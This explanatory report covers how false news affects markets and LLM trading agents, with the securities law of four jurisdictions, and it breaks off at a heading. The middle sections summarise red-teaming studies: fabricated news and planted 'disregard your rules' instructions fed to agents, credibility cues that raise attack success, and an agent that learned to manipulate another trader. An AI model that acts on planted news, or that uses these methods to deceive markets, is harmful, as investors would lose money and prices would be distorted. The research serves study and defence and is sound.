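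Other buyers withdrew, and the Dow was soon down about 9% for the day. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's automatic system paused trading for five seconds, and most share prices recovered within about 20 minutes. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing that day, but he used deceptive orders rather than false text, and researchers dispute how much they contributed to the crash.

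On April 23, 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices soon recovered.

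Many accounts blame programs that read the tweet. By then, news agencies had been selling feeds designed for computers for years, and trading firms used software that scored each story by its subject and by how positive or negative its words were. Such software could make serious mistakes. In 2008, Google's news service treated an undated article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy as new, and the airline's shares fell by about three quarters before trading stopped.

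Still, nobody has shown how much of the selling in 2013 came from such programs. Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems in one paper, but in the other they write that they know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. People could also have sold, and other programs could have reacted to the falling price without reading anything.

In 2013, a denial stopped the fall by removing the reason to sell. The 2010 fall involved no claim to deny, and a very large real sell order kept arriving in a nervous market.

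### Agents that trade for retail investors

The older news-reading programs belonged to professional firms. On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting ordinary customers connect trading agents, programs that use a language model to read news and market data and place orders themselves. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) limited the trial version to shares and said it would add options, crypto and futures later. Each agent has a separate account and can use only the money its owner deposits there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents.

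A person does not have to approve each trade. The Information reports that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Wang and Saxena cite a company figure of more than 150,000 by September. That is about one account for every 180 customers.

Two Democratic members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC in June to ask how it would supervise trading by automated agents. Their 13 questions covered "herding behavior" and correlated decisions among the agents.

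Language model agents can interpret almost any text, but many are slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, at more than four minutes per decision. An agent that slow would have reacted to the 2013 tweet only after the index had reached its low, and might have sold during the recovery.

### How easily false news changes an agent's decision

The most detailed test so far is *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which appeared in October 2026 and covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares. Its main agent follows price trends. It receives recent prices, standard trading indicators and a selection of news, then chooses to buy, sell or hold and states how many shares. Wang and Saxena recorded each decision without any planted text, then added a false item and ran the agent again. They measured

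attack success rate = trials in which the decision changed / all trials

Successes included changes in the number of shares, but 95% were changes of action, such as from holding to selling. Random variation can't explain these changes, because repeating the test 150 times without planted text produced none.

Fabricated news succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted instructions telling the agent to disregard its rules. The gap makes sense because an instruction to abandon the trading strategy conflicts with the agent's task, while acting on news is part of that task. Common defences look for text that resembles a command, so they would miss an invented news story.

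A single concrete false claim worked best, with a success rate of 79%, and a vague statement about market mood worked worst, at 51%. Two of the false claims changed the decision in every trial on all 15 shares. In a smaller test, adding up to 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the effect, although none of them contradicted the false story. A story about a different company had a success rate of only 7%.

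The agent's response depended heavily on superficial signs of credibility. When the researchers removed these signs from a claim that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero, although the alleged event was the same. In this small part of the study, they tested each claim on one share, five times per variation. Another study that Wang and Saxena cite found that the claimed publisher made no difference to AI forecasting systems, so the result may not apply to every kind of agent. But if the result holds, a filter can't simply block text with these signs, because genuine breaking news has them too.

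Success rates also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Invented trading indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was going to hold, but only 12% when it was going to buy, perhaps because real indicators already supported buying.

### Do newer models resist?

The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The researchers also tested five other models with selected attacks that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. In most of the study, they labeled the false item as adversarial, which a real attacker would not do. The table shows the rates with and without that label.

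| Model | Released | Five attacks, labelled | Twelve false stories, labelled | Same stories, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 45% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | Not tested | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Early 2026 | Not tested | 67% | 72% |
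| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 | Not tested | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune until the researchers removed the label and moved the item to the top of the feed. A test that labels the attack can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o overall, but concrete false claims, the strongest kind of attack, changed 43% of its decisions, compared with 93% of GPT-4o's.

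The results are good evidence about cheap agents but weak evidence about the best ones, because none of these models was among the strongest available by October 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that retail traders will choose cheap, fast models because news loses its value quickly. That may be true of people who trade on breaking news, but an investor who rebalances a portfolio once a week has little need for speed. The Information also links Robinhood's launch to the popularity of larger, more expensive models such as Claude Opus.

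Using several agents helped only in some arrangements. On a smaller set of eight shares, a lone agent changed its decision in 75% of trials. The rate fell to 28% when a news analyst passed its findings to a risk evaluator and then to a trader, and to 9% when three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views. The rate was still 74% when three analysts debated before the trader acted. These analysts had all read the same false item, so their agreement added no evidence.

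### Related attacks, and what a changed decision costs

Other researchers report lower rates with subtler text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, built a system that slightly alters real financial news and learns from the trading agent's reactions. In a test on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023, it changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%). The best rival method changed 13, only three fewer. The system also altered the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or fearful, which someone who can only post news could not do. Without that part, it changed 14 decisions. Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns to compare with the news cut the number from 16 to 11.

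The 62% and the 27% aren't directly comparable, because the agents, assets and attacks all differ. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) also found that hostile social media posts can shift the beliefs of analyst agents and materially worsen a team's returns, though some arrangements of agents dampen the effect. In an experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social feed learned by trial and error to manipulate another trader and raised its profit by about 50%.

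A changed decision doesn't always cost the victim money. In the Bitcoin test, the agent earned 23.5% without false news and 22.3% under the strongest attack. It earned more under each of the three rival attacks than it did with no attack, including 52.7% under one of them. Wang and Saxena fed false good news for two months to agents with $10,000 accounts, which left the agents $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one share rose. An attacker can choose what an agent buys without knowing whether the price will rise. To profit reliably, the attacker needs the agents' own orders to move the price, which requires many agents.

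### From one agent to a whole market

*Fake News, Real Crashes* provides little evidence about crashes. Each successful false item led an agent to place orders worth about $16,000, but the study replayed historical prices, so the orders could not change them.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the same researchers, does simulate a market. They first asked three newer, low-cost models what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. A similar story changed only 29% of decisions in the other study, where the agents mostly had no shares to sell.

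All three models also sold every time after reading the forged Emulex press release from 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of trials after reading the original Associated Press tweet, often writing that it was a known hoax. When the researchers replaced President Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. It had apparently recognised a famous event without assessing whether the claim was plausible, so tests that replay old hoaxes can overstate how well a model would handle a new one. Luna usually held its shares after the tweet and wrote that the report needed confirmation.

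The researchers then put copies of these agents into a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100, and each sale moved the price more when the market was volatile. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A run counted as a flash crash if the price fell at least 5%.

| DeepSeek agents | Value of their shares | Runs with a flash crash after the false headline |
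|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 2% |
| 150 | $4.5 million | 30% |
| 200 | $6 million | 92% |
| 300 or more | $9 million or more | 100% |

Speed mattered more than the number of shares. An ordinary seller who sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. When 400 agents who together held the same number of shares sold within about four minutes, the price fell by 9.6% on average.

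Agents that acted at different speeds were much less likely to crash the market. When the time between decisions varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Using a mix of all three models hardly helped. Giving the agents different investing styles cut the crash rate with 200 agents from about 92% to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

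Some agents also made falls worse when there was no false news. In a simulated crash modelled on the one in 2010, the price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when a falling price had left them with a loss. Luna made no difference because it did not react to prices alone. A manipulator could therefore benefit from agents that sell when the price falls, even if they never read the false story.

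### How far the simulation applies

The simulated share was thinly traded, and a real crash would require many agents to own the same company's shares. Wang and Saxena estimate that causing a crash in a market five times deeper would take 1,500 agents, or about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each agent would need to hold $30,000 of that company's shares, and shares owned by so many people are usually far easier to trade.

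The square-root formula from the start of this report gives a rough check. Suppose 1,500 agents each sell $5,000 of shares in a large company with $500 million of daily trading and 2% volatility:

0.84 × 2% × √(7.5 / 500) ≈ 0.2%

Now suppose 150 agents each sell $5,000 of shares in a small company with $5 million of daily trading and 5% volatility:

0.84 × 5% × √(0.75 / 5) ≈ 1.6%

The formula describes average orders, so a sudden burst would probably move the price more, and other traders might add to the selling. Even so, today's retail agents seem too few to crash a large company's shares by themselves. The risk will grow if these agents become much more common or manage more money, or if large funds use similar ones.

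### Do agents and their users trade alike?

When traders make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the limit of this effect with a standard formula. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors, ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors, and N the number of agents. The variance of the average error is

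(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. If ρ is 0.5, half of the variance remains even with a million agents. Ross and colleagues compared seven models across 64 trading scenarios and estimated that about half would remain.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds, buying models from several suppliers would protect less than one might expect. The finding rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so it needs to be repeated with more models.

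Acting alike can also make prices more accurate. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then they gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its stated value. When all the traders were language model agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment doesn't show what false information would do alone.

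Evidence on herding, where traders copy one another, is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Another study in the same survey found that models copy analysts' ratings when shown them. Even agents that ignore one another can all sell at once if they read the same headline and reach the same conclusion. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that the calm seen in some simulated markets may reflect a lack of variety among the agents tested.

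The best evidence from real markets concerns people who use a chatbot, not agents. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to trade. Share prices also moved together less. One common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% on the comparison days. The market-wide part of volatility was 27.5% lower, and trading cost slightly less. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns their individual mistakes into a shared risk.

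That conclusion goes further than the data. The study has no records of what people asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it. It found no significant change in the imbalance between retail buying and selling, which is the most direct sign of investors trading in the same direction. A 5.6% fall in retail trading also seems a small cause for a 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility, and with only 21 outages, a few unusually calm days could affect the result. The study provides some evidence that shared AI advice synchronises trading, but little about how agents would react to a false headline.

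### What trading halts can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. The pause gives people time to check the news and buyers time to return. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These rules took effect in 2013, and the 7% threshold has stopped trading four times, all in March 2020. During the 2010 crash, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the market did not quite reach.

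A false story about one company would almost never move the whole index by 7%, so after 2010 regulators added pauses for single shares, now known as Limit Up-Limit Down. For large companies, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.

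This rule works well against a sudden plunge, such as a share dropping to a penny. It works less well against a fall spread over several minutes, because the average falls too. For example, a share that drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes loses 8% without triggering a pause, because its average over the past five minutes is $96.80, which puts the lower limit at $91.96.

The simulated agents produced falls of this kind. Wang and Saxena added the single-share pause to their market, but it never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The real rule updates its average in steps, so it might start a pause slightly sooner. Stopping the agents' orders directly after a sharp one-minute fall worked much better, reducing the average drop with 400 agents from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Automatic stop-loss orders made the falls far worse. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, each wave of forced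 sales triggered the next until the price had fallen by more than half.

Exchanges can also stop trading because of news, as Nasdaq did with Emulex. But a short halt would do little against an accusation that takes years to disprove, like the one against Farmland Partners.

Halts can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with thresholds of 5% and 7%. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the thresholds, which encouraged people to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt.

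The American market-wide rules and single-share pauses apply only during the regular trading day, so they would not slow a reaction to a false story published in the evening. The single-share pauses also exclude over-the-counter shares, which manipulators often target.

Most crypto trading has no common circuit breaker. Tokens trade around the clock on many platforms in different countries, so if one platform pauses its market, trading continues elsewhere. Many platforms also lend customers money to trade and sell their holdings automatically when losses grow too large, which has much the same effect as a stop-loss order. In October 2025, President Trump's real threat of new tariffs on China set off a fall in crypto prices, during which platforms closed more than $19 billion of such positions within about a day. If traders believed a false announcement, it could trigger the same forced selling.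 Robinhood plans to let its customers' agents trade crypto too.

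## What does securities law forbid?

Knowingly spreading a false story to profit from a share price is illegal in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China. The four systems differ in how they treat careless mistakes, undisclosed positions and false stories spread by people who never trade. None exempts text written by a language model.

Five examples, all about the same listed company, make the rules easier to compare:

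- A forged press release: someone who has bet against the company issues a fake announcement that its chief executive has resigned.
- A false post: a shareholder invents a large contract, posts about it and sells as the price rises.
- A sincere memo: a short seller publishes a critical analysis that she believes, and discloses her position.
- A one-sided memo: every fact is true, but the author leaves out the good news and hides a bet that the shares will fall.
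- A story for web traffic: a writer who owns no shares invents a takeover to earn advertising income.

### Rule 10b-5, element by element

The main American ban on securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. The current text, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, forbids (a) schemes to defraud, (b) untrue statements and misleading omissions, and (c) any other practice that operates as a fraud. In a case about false content, the SEC normally has to prove deception, materiality, scienter and a connection to trading.

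Deception means a false statement or a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what the speaker left out. A memo contains a half-truth if it reports that sales fell by 20% but omits that the company had sold the division responsible for the whole decline. The Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) that a pure omission does not violate part (b), so the author of the one-sided memo violates it only if what she left out makes something she wrote misleading.

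The deception must also be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important, given the total mix of information available. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court's test in Basic v. Levinson (1988) weighs an event's probability against its size. A 10% chance of a takeover that would raise the share price by 50% is worth about 5% of the price, which many investors would care about. Vague praise, such as calling a company "exciting", is usually immaterial.

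Rule 10b-5 requires a state of mind called scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger of misleading people is so obvious that the speaker must have known about it. An honest mistake in the sincere memo would therefore not break the rule, even if it cost shareholders a great deal.

Finally, the deception must be "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security, a phrase that courts read broadly. In SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968), a federal appeals court held that a false statement qualifies if its author made it in a way reasonably calculated to influence investors, even if the author didn't trade. The writer who invents a takeover story to attract web traffic could therefore break Rule 10b-5. But without a trade or a payment, the SEC would have little evidence that she meant to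 deceive investors, and she could say she wrote the story as entertainment.

The rule also requires the use of interstate commerce, the mail or a national exchange, and posting online satisfies that. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money, but investors who sue for damages must show that they bought or sold shares, relied on the deception and lost money because of it. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt.

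### Paid promotion and commodities

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 requires promoters to fully disclose both that they were paid and how much, according to *SEC and FINRA to Securities Influencers* (2023), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. The guide gives the example of the former basketball player Paul Pierce, who settled with the SEC over his promotion of a crypto token.

These cases are easier to bring than fraud cases because the SEC need not show an intent to defraud, as Carlton Fields' *Social Media Influencers Take Center Stage* points out. The promotion doesn't have to be false either. In the 2017 crackdown on paid articles, the SEC charged the promoters with hiding the payments. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions* notes that the SEC did not allege that the articles contained misstatements about the companies.

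But Section 17(b) covers only payments from an underwriter, a dealer or the company that issued the security. It doesn't cover an author's own trading position, and it often wouldn't cover a payment from an ordinary hedge fund for a negative article. In those cases the SEC has to rely on Rule 10b-5, for instance by showing that the author falsely claimed to be independent.

Different rules apply to commodities such as wheat, oil and, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), bitcoin. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, modelled closely on Rule 10b-5, covers intentional or reckless deception in connection with futures, swaps and commodity sales. In the United States, this rule would cover false articles like Sun Zheyuan's about soda ash futures.

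The Commodity Exchange Act also makes it a crime to knowingly send out false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. The report doesn't have to be connected to anyone's trade. So, at least in theory, someone who invents a crop failure to attract web traffic is easier to prosecute than someone who invents a takeover for the same reason.

### The European Union

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, bans market manipulation and attempts at it (Article 15). Under Article 12(1)(c), manipulation includes spreading information, including rumours, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about the price, supply or demand of a financial instrument. The person who spread it must have known, or "ought to have known", that it was false or misleading.

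"Ought to have known" is a lower standard than scienter. Suppose a blogger copies a claim about a factory fire without checking it, when one phone call would have shown it was false. An American court might find this careless but not reckless, while a European regulator could fine the blogger for not making the call.

Article 12(2)(d) deals directly with the one-sided memo. It defines manipulation to include taking a position in an investment, voicing an opinion about it in the media, and profiting from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. A regulator doesn't have to prove that any statement in the memo was false or that the author disbelieved it.

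Article 20 applies even when the author makes no profit. People who publish investment recommendations must take reasonable care to present information objectively and must disclose their interests. More detailed EU rules require them to separate facts from opinions. Professional analysts and self-described experts must also state whether they hold a net long or short position above 0.5% of the company's share capital. An occasional poster is covered only if the post directly proposes an investment decision, such as selling the shares. The sincere memo is legal under these rules if the short seller discloses her position and takes reasonable care with the facts.

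Article 21 of the regulation also protects journalism by requiring regulators to take press freedom and journalists' professional codes into account, unless the author profits from the publication or intends to mislead the market. Criminal law is narrower, because the EU directive on criminal penalties requires member states to punish manipulation only if it is serious and intentional and, for false information, only if the person who spread it or someone else gained from it. The directive doesn't limit the gain to trading profits, so advertising income might count.

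### The United Kingdom

The UK kept a version of the EU regulation after Brexit, so the FCA can also fine people who ought to have known that a story was false. The Financial Services Act 2012 adds two crimes, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years.

Under section 89, it is a crime to make a statement knowing that it is materially false or misleading, to make one while reckless about whether it is, or to dishonestly conceal material facts. The person must also intend to persuade someone to trade, or be reckless about whether their conduct might do so. The writer of the false takeover story could therefore commit this crime without owning any shares, if she knew the story was false and ignored the risk that readers would trade on it.

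Section 90 covers conduct that creates a false impression of an investment's price or value. It could apply to a person running many fake commentators, even if no single post contained a false fact. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person intended to create the impression. They would also have to prove either that the person intended it to make people trade, or that the person expected someone to gain or lose by it and knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was.

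Ordinary fraud is broader still. The Fraud Act 2006 criminalises dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the speaker knows that it is or might be. Nobody has to believe it, which suited the case of Christopher Woolcott, whose forged takeover bid never reached the market. The Act also covers representations submitted to a machine, with or without a human involved, so someone who fed a false report to a trading agent could not argue in their defence that only software read it.

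### China

China's rules are the broadest of the four. Article 56 of the Securities Law bans anyone from fabricating or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the securities market. Article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law, quoted by 金融界, contains a matching ban for futures, which the Sichuan regulator applied to Sun. A person can violate either article without making a trade.

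In Sun's case, the regulator interpreted the requirements of guilty intent and disruption broadly. It found clear evidence of intent in the fact that he published invented stories without checking them. It did not have to show that soda ash prices moved, because it found that he had harmed the normal flow of information in the futures market.

Both laws also set a minimum fine, so even small offenders receive large fines. The fine is one to ten times the illegal gain, but if the gain is below 200,000 yuan, it is between 200,000 and 2 million yuan. Feng Pengpeng was fined the minimum of 200,000 yuan for the false chip-order article, and Sun was fined 400,000 yuan.

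Article 55 of the Securities Law separately bans publicly evaluating a security and then trading in the opposite direction. An author who tells readers to sell and then buys shares to close a short position could violate this ban. In the most serious cases, fabricating market information is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

### How the examples compare

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
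|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged press release | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal, and also forgery | Illegal |
| False post by a shareholder | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Sincere memo, position disclosed | Legal | Legal if the author took reasonable care | Legal if the author took reasonable care | Legal if accurate, riskier if it repeats unchecked claims |
| One-sided memo, position hidden | Illegal if the silence makes a statement misleading | Illegal if the author profits | Illegal if the author profits | Illegal if the author trades against the advice |
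| False story for web traffic | Possibly illegal, but hard to prove | Illegal if the writer knew or should have known | Illegal if the writer knew or should have known | Illegal, with a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan |

The table covers conduct punishable by fines as well as crimes. All four systems ban forgeries and profitable lies, so the country matters most for authors who hide their positions or don't trade. American law protects speakers the most in both cases, partly because the First Amendment protects free speech.

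The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. But in United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. An American version of China's ban would probably be vulnerable to the same objection if it punished people who gained nothing from their lies.

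### When an opinion can be fraud

"I think these shares are worth $5" can't be false in the way that "the factory burned down" can. The main American authority on opinions is the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in Omnicare, a case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Court described three ways in which an opinion can break the law:

- The speaker doesn't hold it. An author who writes "we think this company is worthless" while privately believing that it is sound has made a false statement about her own belief.
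- It contains a false fact. "We think the company is finished because its largest customer has left" is false if the customer hasn't left.
- It implies a basis that doesn't exist. "Having reviewed the accounts, we suspect fraud" is misleading if nobody reviewed the accounts.

Opinions that lack a basis are a particular risk in AI-written research. A language model can describe invented interviews and site visits as fluently as real ones, and an author who publishes the invented ones misleads readers about why they should trust the opinion.

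The Court also set a limit that protects critics. An author doesn't commit fraud just by leaving out a fact that counts against their opinion, because reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting facts. Omnicare was about documents for a share offering, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning in Rule 10b-5 cases.

Another Supreme Court ruling, Lowe v. SEC (1985), protects people who publish investment advice without registering as advisers. The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration after he was convicted of crimes that included taking a client's money, and tried to stop him from publishing newsletters. The Court held that he did not need to register, because the law exempts genuine publications that appear regularly and give every reader the same impersonal advice.

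A newsletter written with AI could qualify for the exemption on the same terms, but a burst of promotional posts timed to move a share's price probably could not, because the Court distinguished disinterested commentary from the work of a "tout". Under Lowe, the state can't require every financial writer to have a licence, so it has to show that a particular writer deceived people. Lowe is not a defence to fraud.

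### Andrew Left

Andrew Left, known as a short seller though he also recommended shares, published research as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*, prosecutors charged him in July 2024. On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of one count of engaging in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. Prosecutors said he made a profit of at least $21 million.

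Left's trades in Nvidia, the chip company, show how the scheme worked. According to *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Left asked a portfolio manager in November 2018, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested compiling the best ideas from other analysts' notes. He then bought positions that included call options expiring three days later. Call options gain value when the share price rises.

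Left next announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected the stock to reach $165 before $120. The shares were trading at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, when they had risen to between $150 and $151, only about a third of the way to his target, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The shares closed at $154 and fell to $144 the next day.

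Nothing in the tweet was plainly untrue, since Left had bought Nvidia and nobody could disprove a forecast, so prosecutors argued that it was a half-truth. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains that they drew on an earlier civil case against a penny-stock promoter, Steven Gallagher. The judge in that case held that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a duty "to tell the whole truth", which includes disclosing a present plan to trade the other way. In September 2025 a jury found Gallagher liable over all 31 stocks in the case, according to Bloomberg's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’ Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025).

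Left argued that forcing him to reveal his trading plans would violate the First Amendment, and that readers lost no property because they received the shares they paid for. The trial court rejected both arguments. After the verdict he wrote that "there were no false statements", according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. That conflicts with the prosecutors' account. They say he hid Citron's financial ties to hedge funds and lied about his own trades, which is an old kind of fraud, by telling CNBC viewers that he had closed only a "small size" of a position when he had closed most of it that day.

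It is harder to say what an honest commentator must do. Left petitioned the SEC in 2025 to clarify how long an investor must wait to sell after praising a share (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026, *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary*). The law sets no fixed period. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence" (*Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*).

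Traders can reduce their legal risk by disclosing their trading plans. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that the short-selling firm Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to start closing a "substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has since added "possibly all". A reader who sees that warning can't easily claim to have been misled when the firm closes its position quickly. But a general disclaimer may not excuse a specific lie. In the SEC's separate civil case against Left, a judge thought it too early to consider his disclaimers (ThinkAdvisor's *Short Seller Loses Bid to Toss SEC Fraud Case* (2025)).

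The conviction may be overturned. Jenkins reports in *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* that Left has asked for a new trial because a prosecution witness, the finance chief of a company Left had criticised, has since become involved in an insider-trading investigation. Nobody has publicly accused the witness of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say no other prosecution witness tied him to an outright false statement, as opposed to an omission. The court was due to hear the request on December 1, 2026, and sentencing is set for December 8. Left faces up to 25 years in prison and is expected to appeal if the verdict stands.

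### The Atlas Trading promoters

In December 2022 prosecutors charged eight men with a pump-and-dump scheme that allegedly made $114 million. The men had large social media followings, and several were linked to Atlas Trading, an online community for share traders. Prosecutors allege that the men misled followers about the shares' prospects and about their own trading, while secretly selling. One defendant has pleaded guilty, and the others deny the charges.

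In 2023 Judge Andrew Hanen rejected the defendants' first argument, that predictions and opinions can't be fraud. He ruled that an opinion given in bad faith to further a conspiracy can be fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meme Stock Influencers Lose Bid to Dismiss Pump-And-Dump Charges* (2023). But in March 2024 he dismissed the case for a different reason.

The charges rest on Section 1348 of the federal criminal code, a 2002 law that covers only schemes to obtain money or property. According to a summary of the dismissal by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that the defendants had only deprived followers of accurate information about their trading plans. The Supreme Court had ruled in Ciminelli v. United States (2023) that such information is not property.

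An appeals court reversed the dismissal on October 2, 2025. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, wrote for the court that the alleged lies had led followers to hand over money, which is property. It didn't matter that they received shares in return, because the Supreme Court had held in Kousisis v. United States (2025) that a person can commit fraud without trying to leave the victim worse off. If a lie persuades someone to pay $1,000 for shares with a market price of $1,000, the fraud is complete, even if the price never falls.

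The appeals court assumed that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether any post was false or material. Matlock, one of the defendants, argues in *Case Status* that his posts said nothing false about any company, and that his trading plans are facts about him, not about the shares. Investors might disagree. Someone buying a thinly traded share for a quick gain would want to know that its promoter planned to sell within the hour, because the sale could lower the price.

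The outcome may depend on which definition of materiality applies. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026), whose lead author helped prosecute the Atlas case, describes the two tests. The usual securities test is whether a reasonable investor would find a statement important. Under the test for ordinary federal fraud, the statement only has to be capable of influencing the people it was aimed at, in this case followers inclined to trust the promoters. This second test would make a conviction easier. As of April 2026, the case was before a new judge and had no trial date.

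The Atlas charges also show why Section 1348 is a poor fit for the false takeover story. Its author wants readers' clicks and isn't trying to get their money or property, so prosecutors would need another law.

### Does it matter that a model wrote the text?

These rules apply in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote a falsehood, such as a forged press release. They cover making, publishing or spreading a statement, and liability depends on what the person responsible knew and intended. Blaming the AI tool did not help Ban Keke, and Bai Yaohua, a Chinese lawyer quoted in 金融界, says that it shouldn't reduce the penalty either.

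AI can still affect the outcome by changing what the author knew. Suppose a model generates a false detail about a company's debts, and a short seller includes it in a sincere memo without checking. In the EU and the UK, she could be fined if she ought to have known that it was false. In China, her failure to check could count as evidence of intent. In the US, the SEC would have to show at least recklessness, and its case would depend on how well she knew that models can generate false information. She would be in much the same position if she had copied the detail from an unreliable website.

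The rules are harder to apply when no person chose to publish the false statement. According to The Regulatory Review, law professor Tom Lin argues that lawmakers designed securities law for people with discernible bad intentions, and that it works poorly for software that makes decisions by itself.

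## Who is liable when a model wrote the text or acted alone?

Someone who publishes a false story is liable for it whether they wrote it themselves or had a model write it. Liability is less certain when an agent posts and trades by itself, because American securities fraud law normally requires that a person meant to deceive or was reckless. Developers and social media platforms are hard to hold liable in the United States unless they know about a particular scheme, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would change this.

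### The person who prompted the model

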